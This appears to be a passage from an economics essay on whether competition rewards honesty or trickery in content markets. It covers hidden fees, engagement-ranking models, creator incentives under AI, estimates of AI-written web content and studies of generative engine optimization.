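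Suppose a site costs $2 a month per reader to run, is worth $3 to each reader, and takes $5 from each in ways that readers don't notice, for a profit of $3 per reader. If a site exposed the practice and charged $3 openly, its profit would fall to $1 per reader, but it would win the entire market, because nobody would knowingly pay $5 for something worth $3. Exposure is therefore more profitable for any site with less than a third of the market, and if there are four or more sites, at least one must be that small. More competitors make honesty more likely here, whereas in the commons model they gave each outlet less reason to protect the trust that all of them shared.

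The result changes if the site is worth only $1.50 to a reader, less than it costs to run. No open price would both attract informed readers and cover the costs, so exposure is never profitable, however many competitors there are. A good alternative can protect a bad product from exposure for a similar reason. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds, where informed investors buy cheap index funds and the rest buy funds whose high fees they ignore. A seller of the expensive funds who explained the fees would only lose customers to the index funds.

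For content, this suggests that rivals will expose lies about things people would still want if they knew the truth. A useful product guide can gain readers by revealing that a competitor invented its test results. But a seller of fake cures has nothing to gain by exposing another, and some customers will only ever hear from such sellers.

Customers can also learn for themselves. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer of a bank's extra fees the longer they stay with it, and they expect consumer magazines to help too. But they also expect firms to invent new hidden charges as customers learn to avoid the old ones, while inexperienced customers keep arriving.

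### The phishing equilibrium

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Robert Shiller make a much broader claim. By "phishing" they mean getting people to do things that benefit the phisher and not the person who falls for it, the "phool". Akerlof told the IMF (2015) that an economy reaches a "phishing equilibrium" when people have taken every chance of more than ordinary profit, including chances to exploit human weaknesses. Shiller stated the pressure premise for the whole economy when he told ProMarket that competition makes phishing worse. In his view, a firm with thin margins can't experiment with dropping the tricks, because it would go out of business.

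Their most relevant example is the credit-rating agencies, which sell information. Akerlof says that the agencies spent almost a century building reputations for accuracy, while the borrowers they rated wanted accurate ratings and wouldn't leave over a low one. As finance became more competitive, an agency that gave low ratings lost business. Investors still relied on the ratings, and before the 2008 crash the agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities. Investors were the audience for the ratings, but the companies seeking ratings chose the agencies, so the case is better evidence about what happens when the subject of a report picks its author than about whether audiences reward honesty.

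The general argument assumes too quickly that a profitable trick will become dominant. Akerlof and Shiller write that if the founders of the cinnamon-roll chain Cinnabon hadn't opened it, someone else would eventually have had a similar idea. That may be true, but other people can still sell salads next door. *Phorced to phish*, a game-theoretic reply to their book, finds that honesty sometimes gives a trader an advantage. Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* criticizes Akerlof and Shiller for making phishing sound unavoidable, and cites the crude spam that filled inboxes in the 1990s, before effective filters existed. The spammers had found a real weakness, but filters later made it much easier to separate spam from ordinary mail.

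### How the cost of checking can ruin quality

Often there is no such filter. Akerlof mentioned Indian housewives who had to pick stones out of their rice. Someone had added the stones on purpose because they matched the grains. The women could judge the quality of the rice, but it took time. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models how this kind of effort affects a market for content.

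In their model, each provider publishes one item per period. High-quality items cost more to make, but both kinds earn the same revenue per view. Consumers have time for only a fraction of the items. Passive consumers pick at random. Active consumers give up some payoff to search, take the high-quality items first, and fill any remaining time with low-quality ones. Among both providers and consumers, the choice with the higher payoff becomes more common, as in the selection model. The table gives the values for two cases from the paper.

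| Symbol | Meaning | Quality collapses | Quality survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of providers | 20 | 20 |
| *n* | Number of consumers | 100 | 100 |
| σ | Fraction of items each consumer has time for | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bH − bL | Extra benefit to a consumer from a high-quality item | 1 | 3 |
| cA | Cost of searching, per period | 10 | 2 |
| *r* | Pay per view | 1 | 1 |
| cH | Extra cost of making a high-quality item | 2 | 2 |

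Searching is worth little when almost every item is good, because passive consumers get good items anyway. It is also worth little when hardly any are good, because there is nothing to find. Searching pays best when there are just enough good items to fill an active consumer's time, which happens when the share of good items equals σ. An active consumer then sees *m*σ good items, and a passive one sees *m*σ². The difference is *m*σ(1 − σ) items, each worth bH − bL more than a low-quality one. Searching can therefore never pay if

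*m* · σ · (1 − σ) · (bH − bL) < cA.

In the first case, each consumer has time for ten items. At best, searching yields ten good items instead of five, but this gain of 5 is less than the search cost of 10, so consumers stop searching. Good items then get no more views than bad ones, so providers stop paying to make them, and quality falls to zero whatever the starting point.

In the second case, searching can gain a consumer at most 15 and costs only 2. The market can settle with about 93 percent of providers making high-quality items and only about 4 percent of consumers searching. A passive consumer then gets, on average, two thirds of a low-quality item out of every ten. Searching would replace that fraction with high-quality items, and at 3 per item the gain exactly equals the cost of 2.

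So few searchers are enough because a provider needs only two extra views to recover the cost of quality. The active 4 percent of consumers contribute about 37 views, spread over 19 good items, or about two each. A good item therefore gets roughly 50 views and a bad one 48. The other 96 percent benefit from this small difference without searching.

### Why quality can still collapse, and why pay may not help

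Even with the second set of numbers, a market with no good items and no searchers stays that way. A consumer who started searching would find nothing good, and a provider who started making good items would have no active consumers to notice them. Searching isn't worthwhile until about 7 percent of items are good, and making good items isn't worthwhile until nearly 4 percent of consumers search. Both shares shrink back to zero if they are below those levels and start to grow if they are above them. Chujyo and colleagues therefore recommend making quality easier to recognize before it deteriorates.

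Paying providers more per view can't prevent quality from collapsing in a market that meets the collapse condition, because it doesn't affect whether a consumer gains by searching. With no active consumers, good and bad items get equal views, so higher pay rewards both equally. In the first case, quality would still eventually fall to zero even if the pay were multiplied by a thousand.

Higher pay also has little effect on quality in the second case. If pay doubled, the share of providers making good items would stay at 93 percent, and half as many active consumers would be needed to keep it there. Pay matters more when it is very low. At 0.03 per view instead of 1, the market could settle with every consumer searching but only 75 percent of items good. Below 0.02, even an item that all 100 consumers watched wouldn't earn back its extra cost of 2, and quality would collapse even though searching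 took little effort.

### What AI does to the cost of checking

Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI raises the cost of searching by adding to the material consumers must sort through. In the second case, raising that cost from 2 to 14 would gradually lower the share of good items from 93 to 53 percent. Above 15, the share would drop to zero, so a platform's quality could decline slowly for years and then collapse suddenly.

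AI can also make checking easier. Suppose consumers have time for only ten items, however many are available, and an active consumer has to check every available item, with each check adding 0.1 to the search cost. With 20 items, this gives the original search cost of 2. The benefit of searching can't exceed 30, because ten good items are worth at most 30 more than ten bad ones, but the search cost keeps growing with the number of items. Quality collapses at about 290 items. If an AI tool cut the search cost per item to a tenth, the limit would move to about 3,000. In this extension of the model, a tenfold increase in content roughly cancels a tenfold improvement in checking.

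This depends on the tool recognizing quality, not just finding more items. *Competition in search markets with naive consumers* (Gamp and Krähmer, 2022) studies a market in which some shoppers misjudge products and firms design inferior goods to attract them. In the model, the share of superior goods falls to zero as searching becomes effortless. People who can't judge what they see gain little from seeing more of it, and they are more likely to find something that looks better than it is. For example, a larger selection of pictures wouldn't help a reader who couldn't pass the *Süddeutsche*'s picture quiz.

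### From quality to honesty

Chujyo and colleagues model quality and leave misinformation to future work. Their model would count an accurate post that took five minutes to write as low-effort content. It can represent honesty only where accuracy takes more effort than inaccuracy, which is true of reporting but often not of product descriptions.

The model would also need to separate the benefit that consumers notice from the benefit they receive. People can usually tell when a video has bored them, but someone who believes a false article may be satisfied with it. In the second case, a good item is really worth 3 more than a bad one. If consumers noticed a difference of less than 0.4, searching would no longer seem worth its cost of 2, and quality would collapse. Partisans who prefer a slanted story to an accurate one notice a negative difference, so they wouldn't look for accuracy even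 if checking were free.

Finally, passive consumers in the model watch good and bad items equally often, whereas under the reward premise the less honest item draws more of the audience. A good item in the second case has an advantage of only two views out of about fifty, so even a slight preference for false items would matter. If each false item drew two extra views from passive consumers, it would take roughly twice as many active consumers to keep honest providers in business. A platform that ranks items by engagement can add those views itself.

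## Creators competing for an algorithm's recommendation

A printed newspaper was sold as a bundle, so the comics could help pay for the correspondents, and the publisher knew how many copies had sold but not which story had sold them. On a social network, a program picks items for each reader one at a time, so each item has to compete on its own. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of roughly 100,000 people in 48 markets, 54 percent of whom had used social or video networks for news in the previous week. Even a publisher that depends on subscriptions can't ignore these networks, because it finds new subscribers there.

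A program that ranks by engagement can spread falsehood even if creators don't change what they write. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a model in which people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do. If the program gives likes and shares more weight, the items that please extreme users move up, and everyone sees more of them. Engagement rises, and what people read is further from the truth on average, even though the available articles are the same. Creators also notice what the program promotes, and can change what they make in response.

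### The model

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, describe each post by two numbers. Quality, *q*, reflects effort that benefits the user, such as checking facts. Gaming, *g*, reflects tricks such as clickbait that raise engagement and make the user worse off. A post can be high in both. Some tricks are dishonest, like a headline that exaggerates the story, but others, like an angry tone, may not mislead anyone.

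Two or more creators compete for a single recommendation in four stages:

1. Each creator chooses *q* and *g* for one post without seeing the others' choices, and pays to make it.
2. A user arrives. Users may differ in how well they tolerate tricks. The creators know the mix of users but not which one will come.
3. The platform, which knows this user's tolerance, sets aside any post that would leave the user worse off than going elsewhere. It recommends whichever remaining post has the highest engagement score, and breaks ties at random.
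4. The user views the post if it is at least as good as leaving.

The creator who wins the recommendation earns a prize of 1. The others have spent their money for nothing.

The model also assumes that a creator who puts a little more effort into tricks gains more engagement than one who puts the same extra effort into quality. This amounts to the reward premise, so the model can't be evidence for it.

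### A small version

This illustration has two creators and identical users. Content with quality *q* and tricks *g* gets engagement of *q* + *g* and gives the user a utility of *q* − *g*. The user leaves if utility is below zero. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1, and each unit of tricks costs *c*, which is less than 1. This is a special case of the paper's retweet example, in which a creator can win retweets with better content or, at lower cost, with sensational language.

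Adding tricks is the cheapest way to raise a post's engagement, as long as the post has fewer than the user will tolerate. Creators therefore add them until *g* = *q*. One more unit would drive the user away unless the creator also added a unit of quality, so better posts have more tricks. A post of quality *q* then costs *q*(1 + *c*). Nobody will spend more than 1 to win a prize of 1, so quality can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*), which is 0.83 if *c* is 0.2 and 0.56 if *c* is 0.8.

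A creator who always made posts of the same quality would lose to a rival who made slightly better ones. In equilibrium, each creator therefore chooses a quality uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum of 1/(1 + *c*). A post of quality *q* then wins with probability *q*(1 + *c*), which equals the cost of making it, so creators break even on average whatever quality they choose. The platform recommends the better of the two posts, whose average quality is two thirds of the maximum.

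The table compares this with a platform that ranks by quality alone and one that recommends posts at random.

| | Engagement ranking, *c* = 0.2 | Engagement ranking, *c* = 0.8 | Quality ranking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quality anyone makes | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
| Average quality of the recommended post | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average engagement | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Average utility of the user | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
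| Average profit of each creator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

### The theorems and their conditions

Immorlica and colleagues prove that higher-quality posts also use more tricks when users are identical and tricks take effort or money. If users differ in how well they tolerate tricks, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across all posts.

Immorlica and colleagues also prove that, when all users are identical, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what people view. No post can win without tricks, so when tricks take more effort, creators have less left for quality. They infer that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. But the users in the table get nothing out of the platform at either level of effort, because the extra quality comes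 with extra tricks that cancel it.

The theorem applies only while tricks take less effort than quality to produce the same engagement. In the small version, if *c* rose above 1, creators would drop tricks altogether and average quality would jump to 0.67. Increasing the effort that tricks require therefore backfires unless it increases enough to exceed the effort that quality requires.

Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking when users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, though not when users are identical. A post full of tricks then drives some users away, so each creator aims at one group, can expect to win fewer users, and puts less effort into quality. Suppose half the users tolerate almost no tricks, while for the other half each unit of tricks does 2 units of harm. Tricks take no effort, and a post with no tricks and no effort put into quality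 gives every user a utility of 1. The paper's formulas then give an average engagement of 0.41 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. Under engagement ranking, both creators aim at the tolerant half a quarter of the time, and intolerant users then find nothing worth viewing. The proof applies only when there are many groups, but numerical estimates in the paper suggest that two are enough.

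A platform that could measure quality might therefore have a commercial reason to rank by it. Field evidence on other ways of ranking is mixed. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* discusses a test of alternative rankings on three platforms. Engagement fell on two and rose on Twitter, leaving the average about the same. The theorem, however, describes what happens after creators have adapted to a new ranking.

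One theorem shows that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It assumes that users are identical and get some value from a post that took no effort, such as a friend's holiday snapshot. Suppose that value is 0.5. When recommendations are random, effort doesn't help a creator win, so creators make no effort and users get 0.5. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until users lose nearly all of that 0.5. In the small version, users get 0.002 on average if *c* is 0.2 and 0.03 if it is 0.8, so making tricks harder to produce leaves users slightly better off here, even though quality falls.

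If effortless posts are worth nothing, users get zero from both systems, as in the table. With two kinds of users, either system can come out ahead. Random recommendation also comes out ahead only by sacrificing quality, which may be fine for snapshots but would not work for investigative reporting.

The harm in all these results comes from the engagement score, not from ranking as such. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models an advertising-funded platform that bases creators' exposure on the quality of their content. The model leaves out tricks. Creators who expect more exposure work harder, and their better content attracts more viewers. The platform still sometimes recommends posts that aren't worth viewers' time, to encourage the creators who make them.

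### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in tweets from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025). According to CloudResearch's page of the same title, 806 people took part a total of 1,730 times in February 2023. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them. Immorlica and colleagues measured tricks by the reader's rating of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes.

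The table gives the rank correlations between anger and likes. A value of 1 would mean that angrier tweets always had more likes, and 0 would mean no such tendency.

| | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

These correlations are weak, though all but the last are statistically significant. The largest accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in how tweets rank by likes. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, since they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the same correlations would appear even if the angry tweets were worse, so the data are consistent with the model but barely test it.

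The audit's own results are better evidence for the model's assumptions. Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking amplified emotional content hostile to other groups, and users said it made them feel worse. In another experiment, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), hiding toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced the time they spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements they saw. Hostility therefore seems to work as a trick in the model's sense.

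### Which premises the model supports

The model gives strong theoretical support to the pressure premise. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and one creator in the small version refuses to use tricks. An honest post with an engagement score of 0.5 costs 0.5 to make and beats the rival's post 30 percent of the time, so it loses 0.2 on average. Honest posts of any other quality above zero also lose on average, so the honest creator does best by making no effort.

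The model gives much less support to the shared-loss premise. Creators break even under both engagement ranking and quality ranking, because they compete just as hard on quality, so a rule against tricks would gain them nothing. In the example with two groups of users, they would lose from such a rule. Each creator earns an average of 0.25 under engagement ranking, because aiming at different groups softens the competition, and nothing under quality ranking. Creators would be better off only if they could agree to stop making an effort of any kind. In this model, the harm from tricks falls on users, so creators have no reason to campaign for a rule against tricks.

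Users' freedom to leave is a partial remedy. In the small version, every post made with any effort has tricks, but creators still provide quality because users wouldn't tolerate the tricks without it. However, the model assumes that users know what a post is worth to them before they view it, which they often don't if the story is false. If users in the small version noticed only half the harm that tricks did, creators could add two units of tricks for each unit of quality. With *c* at 0.2, the average user would then unknowingly lose 0.48 by viewing the recommended post.

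In practice, engagement ranking doesn't seem to drive people away. The Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more often and spend more time than users with chronological feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and found that switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement.

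*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which random posts replaced ranked ones. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27 percent, mainly because the users most interested in them used the platform less.

These experiments don't refute the theorem about random recommendation, because they measured how users reacted to a different feed, whereas the theorem depends on creators changing what they post when everyone's feed changes. People may also keep returning to a feed that they would be better off without. Still, platforms have little reason to fear that engagement ranking will drive users away, so leaving is a weak remedy.

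### Whether creators respond to the ranking

The model depends on creators changing their work to suit the program, and *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that they do. Shen compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major American newspapers from 2017 to 2024. The online headlines used more partisan language. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content, partly by giving less weight to shares and comments. The language of the online headlines immediately became closer to that of the print headlines.

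Shen also estimated a model of readers, outlets and the platform. In this model, Facebook's ranking roughly tripled the reward for slant that readers' tastes alone would have given. Removing that extra reward would eliminate about 90 percent of the slant that outlets added online. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the shift in headlines.

Shen measured slant by counting phrases typical of one party or the other in Congress. Such a phrase may mislead by selection or merely show which side a paper is on, so slant isn't the same as dishonesty. The gap in emotional tone between print and online headlines didn't change after the announcement. But the study shows that established newspapers adjusted their wording to suit a ranking system and partly reversed the adjustment when the reward shrank, so a shift made for this reason can be undone.

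Platforms have also tried to penalize tricks directly. In 2014 Facebook warned in *News Feed FYI* that clickbait could drown out the posts people cared about. The company began to check whether people who clicked on a link spent time reading the article or came straight back, a way to estimate quality separately from clicks. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) studied a change that demoted posts designed to bait users into engaging. Recently established news sites lost referrals from Facebook relative to Twitter, although there is some evidence that the more internet-savvy sites recovered faster.

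In the small version, mildly demoting tricks would achieve nothing. With *c* at 0.2, tricks remain worthwhile until the platform gives them less than a fifth of the weight it gives quality.

### When a language model does the ranking

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated creators who adapt to a language model's ranking. In each round, the model ranked five to ten documents for each of 20 queries in a subject area. A statistical program compared the top 10 percent of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings and citations, and picked the five that best predicted a high ranking. Another language model then rewrote some of the losing documents to match the winners on those features. A third model judged the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

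After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality had fallen in all six subject areas, by an average of 0.07. It was low to begin with. In retail, for example, it fell from 0.11 to 0.06. When the researchers had documents rewritten to match random targets instead, the correlation didn't fall in retail or debate, and it fell much less in news. Pursuing a high ranking therefore seems to have caused most of the decline in those areas.

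The documents hardly got worse, and in retail their average quality rose. This fits the theory's prediction that quality can hold up when creators compete for rank. However, Gao and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve facts and invent nothing, and an audit found fabrication in only 3.4 percent of rewrites. A seller trying to rank higher might not give those instructions.

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, show why a platform may find such sellers hard to punish. They study AI systems that answer questions by summarizing and citing web pages, whose owners rewrite them to win citations. The platform can penalize pages that look manipulated, but if good pages use the same tricks, it buries them too. In simplified form, the platform's best penalty is proportional to

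*B* − *k*ρ, or zero if this is negative.

Here *B* measures how well a penalty reduces citations of manipulated pages, ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation, and *k* reflects how much the platform loses by demoting good pages. If *B* were 0.3 and *k* were 0.5, the penalty would shrink as the correlation rose and reach zero at a correlation of 0.6. The formula is approximate and holds only for small penalties. Immorlica and colleagues' theorem implies that competition raises the correlation, so competition both increases manipulation and reduces the platform's incentive to penalize it.

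Xu and colleagues propose that platforms also reward pages for making checkable facts more prominent. A rewritten headphone page would earn credit for highlighting an eight-hour battery life, but not for adding "industry-leading". In simulations on three sets of queries, this approach beat the best competing defence by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combined resistance to manipulation with usefulness. But the system checks facts against the page's original version, so a seller who had overstated the battery life from the start would also earn credit.

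## What cheap AI writing changes

AI has made articles cheap to write, but reporting still costs money. Suppose an honest article needs $100 of reporting and $50 of writing, while an invented one needs only the writing. If readers can't tell them apart, both earn the same, and people keep publishing invented articles until each article earns only $50. An honest publisher then loses $100 on every article. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1, people publish more invented articles until each article earns only $1. The honest article now costs $101, so it still loses $100. Cheaper writing therefore doesn't increase the publisher's loss per article, and an owner who could bear that loss before can bear it now. If AI also made reporting cheaper, the loss would shrink.

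Cheaper writing does increase the number of articles. If readers' attention is worth $50,000 in total, it can support 1,000 invented articles at the old cost of $50 each, or 50,000 at the new cost of $1. In Chujyo and colleagues' model, that much extra material can make consumers give up looking for good items.

Game theorists have also modelled what happens when AI learns from creators' work, competes with it, or lets rivals borrow from it. Because these models cover quality or variety but not truth, they can help us assess the pressure and shared-loss premises but not whether falsehood wins an audience.

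### Feeding a competitor

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform whose AI learns from the creators it competes with. The platform first announces ρ, the fraction of its AI revenue that it will pay to creators who share their work. Each creator then chooses the quality of its work and how much of it to share. The AI's quality is α times the total quality shared, and visitors divide their attention among the creators and the AI in proportion to quality.

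For any given levels of quality, a creator does best by sharing everything if

ρ > *x* / (*X* + α*S*),

and by sharing nothing if ρ is below that threshold. Here *x* is the creator's own quality, *X* is the total quality of all the creators' work, and *S* is the quality that the others share. A creator who shares gets paid for it but strengthens a rival that takes visitors from everyone. Small creators bear little of that loss themselves, so they share first. That raises *S*, which lowers the threshold for the rest, and more of them share. Keinan and Ben-Porat liken this cascade to the prisoner's dilemma.

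An example with ten equal creators shows the resemblance. Suppose the platform's visitors are worth 100 in total, α is 0.5, and the platform pays out 12 percent of its AI revenue. The table gives one creator's revenue.

| | None of the others share | All nine others share |
|---|---|---|
| **Creator withholds** | 10.00 | 6.90 |
| **Creator shares** | 10.10 | 7.07 |

Each creator earns slightly more by sharing, whatever the others do, but when all ten share, each earns 29 percent less than if none did. If quality stays fixed, creators as a group lose unless the platform gives them all of its AI revenue.

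The more creators there are, the smaller the share of AI revenue the platform has to pay. With a thousand equal creators, just over 0.1 percent would be enough to start the cascade. But a creator who accounted for 40 percent of all the quality would hold out for more than 40 percent of the revenue as long as nobody else was sharing.

The creators face a dilemma here because only human work attracts visitors to the platform, and the AI merely diverts them. In an extension of the model, the AI's output attracts visitors too. If visits grew in proportion to total quality, one creator's sharing would not hurt the others, and the dilemma would disappear. The creators are also choosing whether to license their work, not whether to tell the truth, so their choice affects what audiences get indirectly. In the paper's simulations, creators put less into their work when the AI is more capable, unless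 the platform passes on nearly all the AI revenue.

### A glut of what AI makes easily

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, looks at variety in content. Each creator and consumer prefers some version of the same thing, such as a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Creators can make their preferred version by hand at a cost, use AI for free and get a random version from the mix it tends to produce, or quit. Creators earn more from a picture when its version is scarce relative to demand.

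In equilibrium, the mix of pictures on the platform matches demand perfectly only if the AI's mix does. If the platform's mix matched demand but the AI's didn't, every picture would earn the same, and AI pictures, which cost nothing to make, would be more profitable than handmade ones. Every creator would then switch to AI, and the platform's mix would become the AI's and stop matching demand.

Suppose half of consumers want pictures of Labradors and half want pictures of Shiba Inus, but 90 percent of the AI's pictures show Labradors. A picture earns its creator $1 when supply matches demand, and making one by hand costs $1. With the settings from Chaimanowong's similar example, about 95 percent of creators use AI, 14 percent of the pictures show Shiba Inus, and total engagement is 8 percent lower than before AI.

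The creators, however, are better off, since they only broke even before AI and now clear about 87 cents each. They gain whatever the particular numbers are, provided that all of them were in business beforehand. AI leaves some version in short supply, so making that version by hand pays better than before. If it also paid better than using AI, more of the creators who like that version would make it by hand until the advantage was gone. Using AI must therefore pay at least as much, so every creator earns more than before. The consumers and the platform bear the loss, so the shared-loss premise fails.

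Paying extra for pictures that earn above some threshold brings the mix closer to demand but never fully matches it. The distortion would also shrink if creators could easily steer the AI towards scarce versions, but Chaimanowong argues that steering beyond a certain level of detail takes effort too. Too many Labrador pictures reduces variety, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

### Borrowing from rivals

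AI tools also let creators benefit from one another's work, since a model may have trained on a rival's article or may look it up while drafting. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) models creators who each choose how much effort to make, where one creator's effort also raises the quality of the others' work. The platform can observe quality but not effort, so it divides attention by quality. Ohayon and colleagues worry that creators will make less effort because they benefit from their rivals' work, and that the rivals will then make less effort too.

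They prove that two standard ways of dividing attention can be unstable. One gives all of it to the best creator, and the other divides it in proportion to quality. For each, there are cases with no Nash equilibrium in which every creator settles on a definite level of effort.

The winner-takes-all contest is unstable for the same reason that creators in the engagement-ranking model chose their quality at random. A rival can beat any settled level of effort by trying slightly harder, until competing is no longer worth the effort and one competitor gives up. This instability also occurs without AI, and it doesn't mean that quality collapses.

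Free-riding can reduce creators' effort without harming the audience. Suppose two creators divide attention in proportion to quality, and each unit of effort costs half of what all the attention is worth. Without borrowing, a creator's quality equals its effort, and both choose an effort of 0.5. With borrowing, suppose a creator's quality is *x*(1 + *y*), where *x* is its own effort and *y* is its rival's. Both then cut their effort to about 0.37, but their quality stays at 0.5 because what they borrow exactly replaces the effort they save. Both creators are better off, and the audience gets content of the same quality. Other formulas would give other results, but free-riding doesn't necessarily make content worse.

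### AI search engines and the publishers they rely on

Competition may also lead the companies that run AI search engines to undermine the publishers they depend on. A publisher earns less when an engine uses its work to answer a question than when the reader visits its site. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models several engines that draw on the same publishers. A company that limits how much its engine takes bears the full loss from doing so but, if there are *m* engines, gets only one *m*-th of the benefit. In the model, companies therefore take too much even if they care about the long run.

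Suppose each engine's earnings are proportional to the rate at which it extracts answers times what remains of the publishers' work (1 minus the average rate). A single engine would choose a rate of 1/2, two competing engines would each choose 2/3, and five would each choose 5/6. Combined earnings would fall from 0.25 with one engine to 0.22 with two and 0.14 with five.

This is another case of the commons model, and every engine would gain from a rule that bound them all. It also affects honesty more directly than a glut of articles about Labradors does, because publishers' revenue pays for reporting. If nobody can afford to carry out an investigation, the engines have no findings to summarize.

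### How much of the web AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of web pages (between 22.9 and 24.4 percent) contained text that AI had written or edited. The study used 5.1 million pages from snapshots of the public web going back to 2019. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

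These figures cover all pages then online, including old ones, so AI's share of new pages is presumably higher, though it may not be growing as fast. Visokay and colleagues cite a count by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

The estimate relies on two programs that detect AI text, and both make many mistakes.

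| | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Learned from labelled examples of human and AI text | Measures how predictable a text is to language models |
| Share of fully AI-written English texts it catches | 72% | 73% |
| Share of texts co-written with AI it catches | 94% | 34% |
| Share of non-English AI texts it catches | 36% | 15% |

The detectors also flag some human writing as AI-generated. On pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of those written only in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language.

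A raw count of flagged pages is therefore too high in the early years and can be too low in later ones. Suppose 33 percent of English-only pages now contain AI text, which is close to the researchers' estimate. A detector that catches 72 percent of them and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of the rest would flag only 27 percent of all pages. Visokay and colleagues correct for both kinds of error, but their estimate is probably still a little low because the two detectors tend to miss the same texts.

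Such corrections work across millions of pages but can't establish who wrote any particular page. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

### Accuracy and audience

More AI writing doesn't necessarily mean more dishonesty. A dog-walking service that uses AI to write up its prices and opening hours hasn't misled anyone. Visokay and colleagues measured who or what wrote the pages, not whether they were true, and their count includes pages that a person wrote and AI only polished. A web that is 24 percent AI-written could be more accurate than the old one or less.

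They measured where AI text appears by ranking websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. Among the few hundred top sites, which include the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. Among the lowest-ranked sites, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal pages, 27.5 percent did. The bottom two of six tiers accounted for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021.

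Other comparisons show a similar pattern. AI text appeared on 29.5 percent of .com pages but about 6 percent of government and university pages. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. The audit found signs of AI use in about 9 percent of them, mostly in small local papers.

People probably see less AI text than a count of pages suggests. A site's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of by number of pages lowers the AI share from 24 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. Real readers also arrive through search engines and social feeds, which could show them much more AI text or much less.

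The sites with the most reputation to lose use AI text least, which gives some support to the idea that reputation restrains publishers. But a university may also use less of it because it has more staff to write its pages than a roofing contractor does. And using AI to write a page is not in itself a lapse that concern for reputation should prevent.

### Writing for AI assistants

Publishers and sellers also compete for citations from AI assistants, as in Xu and colleagues' model. Rewriting pages to win these citations is known as generative engine optimization. It can involve adding statistics or quotations, adopting a more authoritative tone, or putting a summary at the top. All of these changes can be made without lying, although an added statistic may be invented.

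*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) varied how many competitors used a technique to see whether their advantages cancelled out. The researchers used about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, including product descriptions, news articles and debate texts. They had a language model rewrite a document, then checked whether an assistant cited it earlier than before.

When a single competitor rewrote its page, only three of the 54 combinations of technique and subject brought a statistically significant gain. The best was a summary written for the AI, which moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. Of those products, 61 percent didn't move, 26 percent rose and 13 percent fell. Putting a product first in the list that the assistant received moved it up 2.77 places, so ordinary search ranking mattered far more than the wording. With a different assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku,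 none of the techniques helped significantly.

Puerto and colleagues then let more of the competitors use the two best techniques. The average gain per user shrank steadily and approached zero when all of them had adopted the same technique. This was nearly inevitable, because one page can rise in a ranking only if another falls. The first page to adopt a technique could still have gained a large advantage, but in most cases it gained hardly any.

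### What happens to pages that hold out

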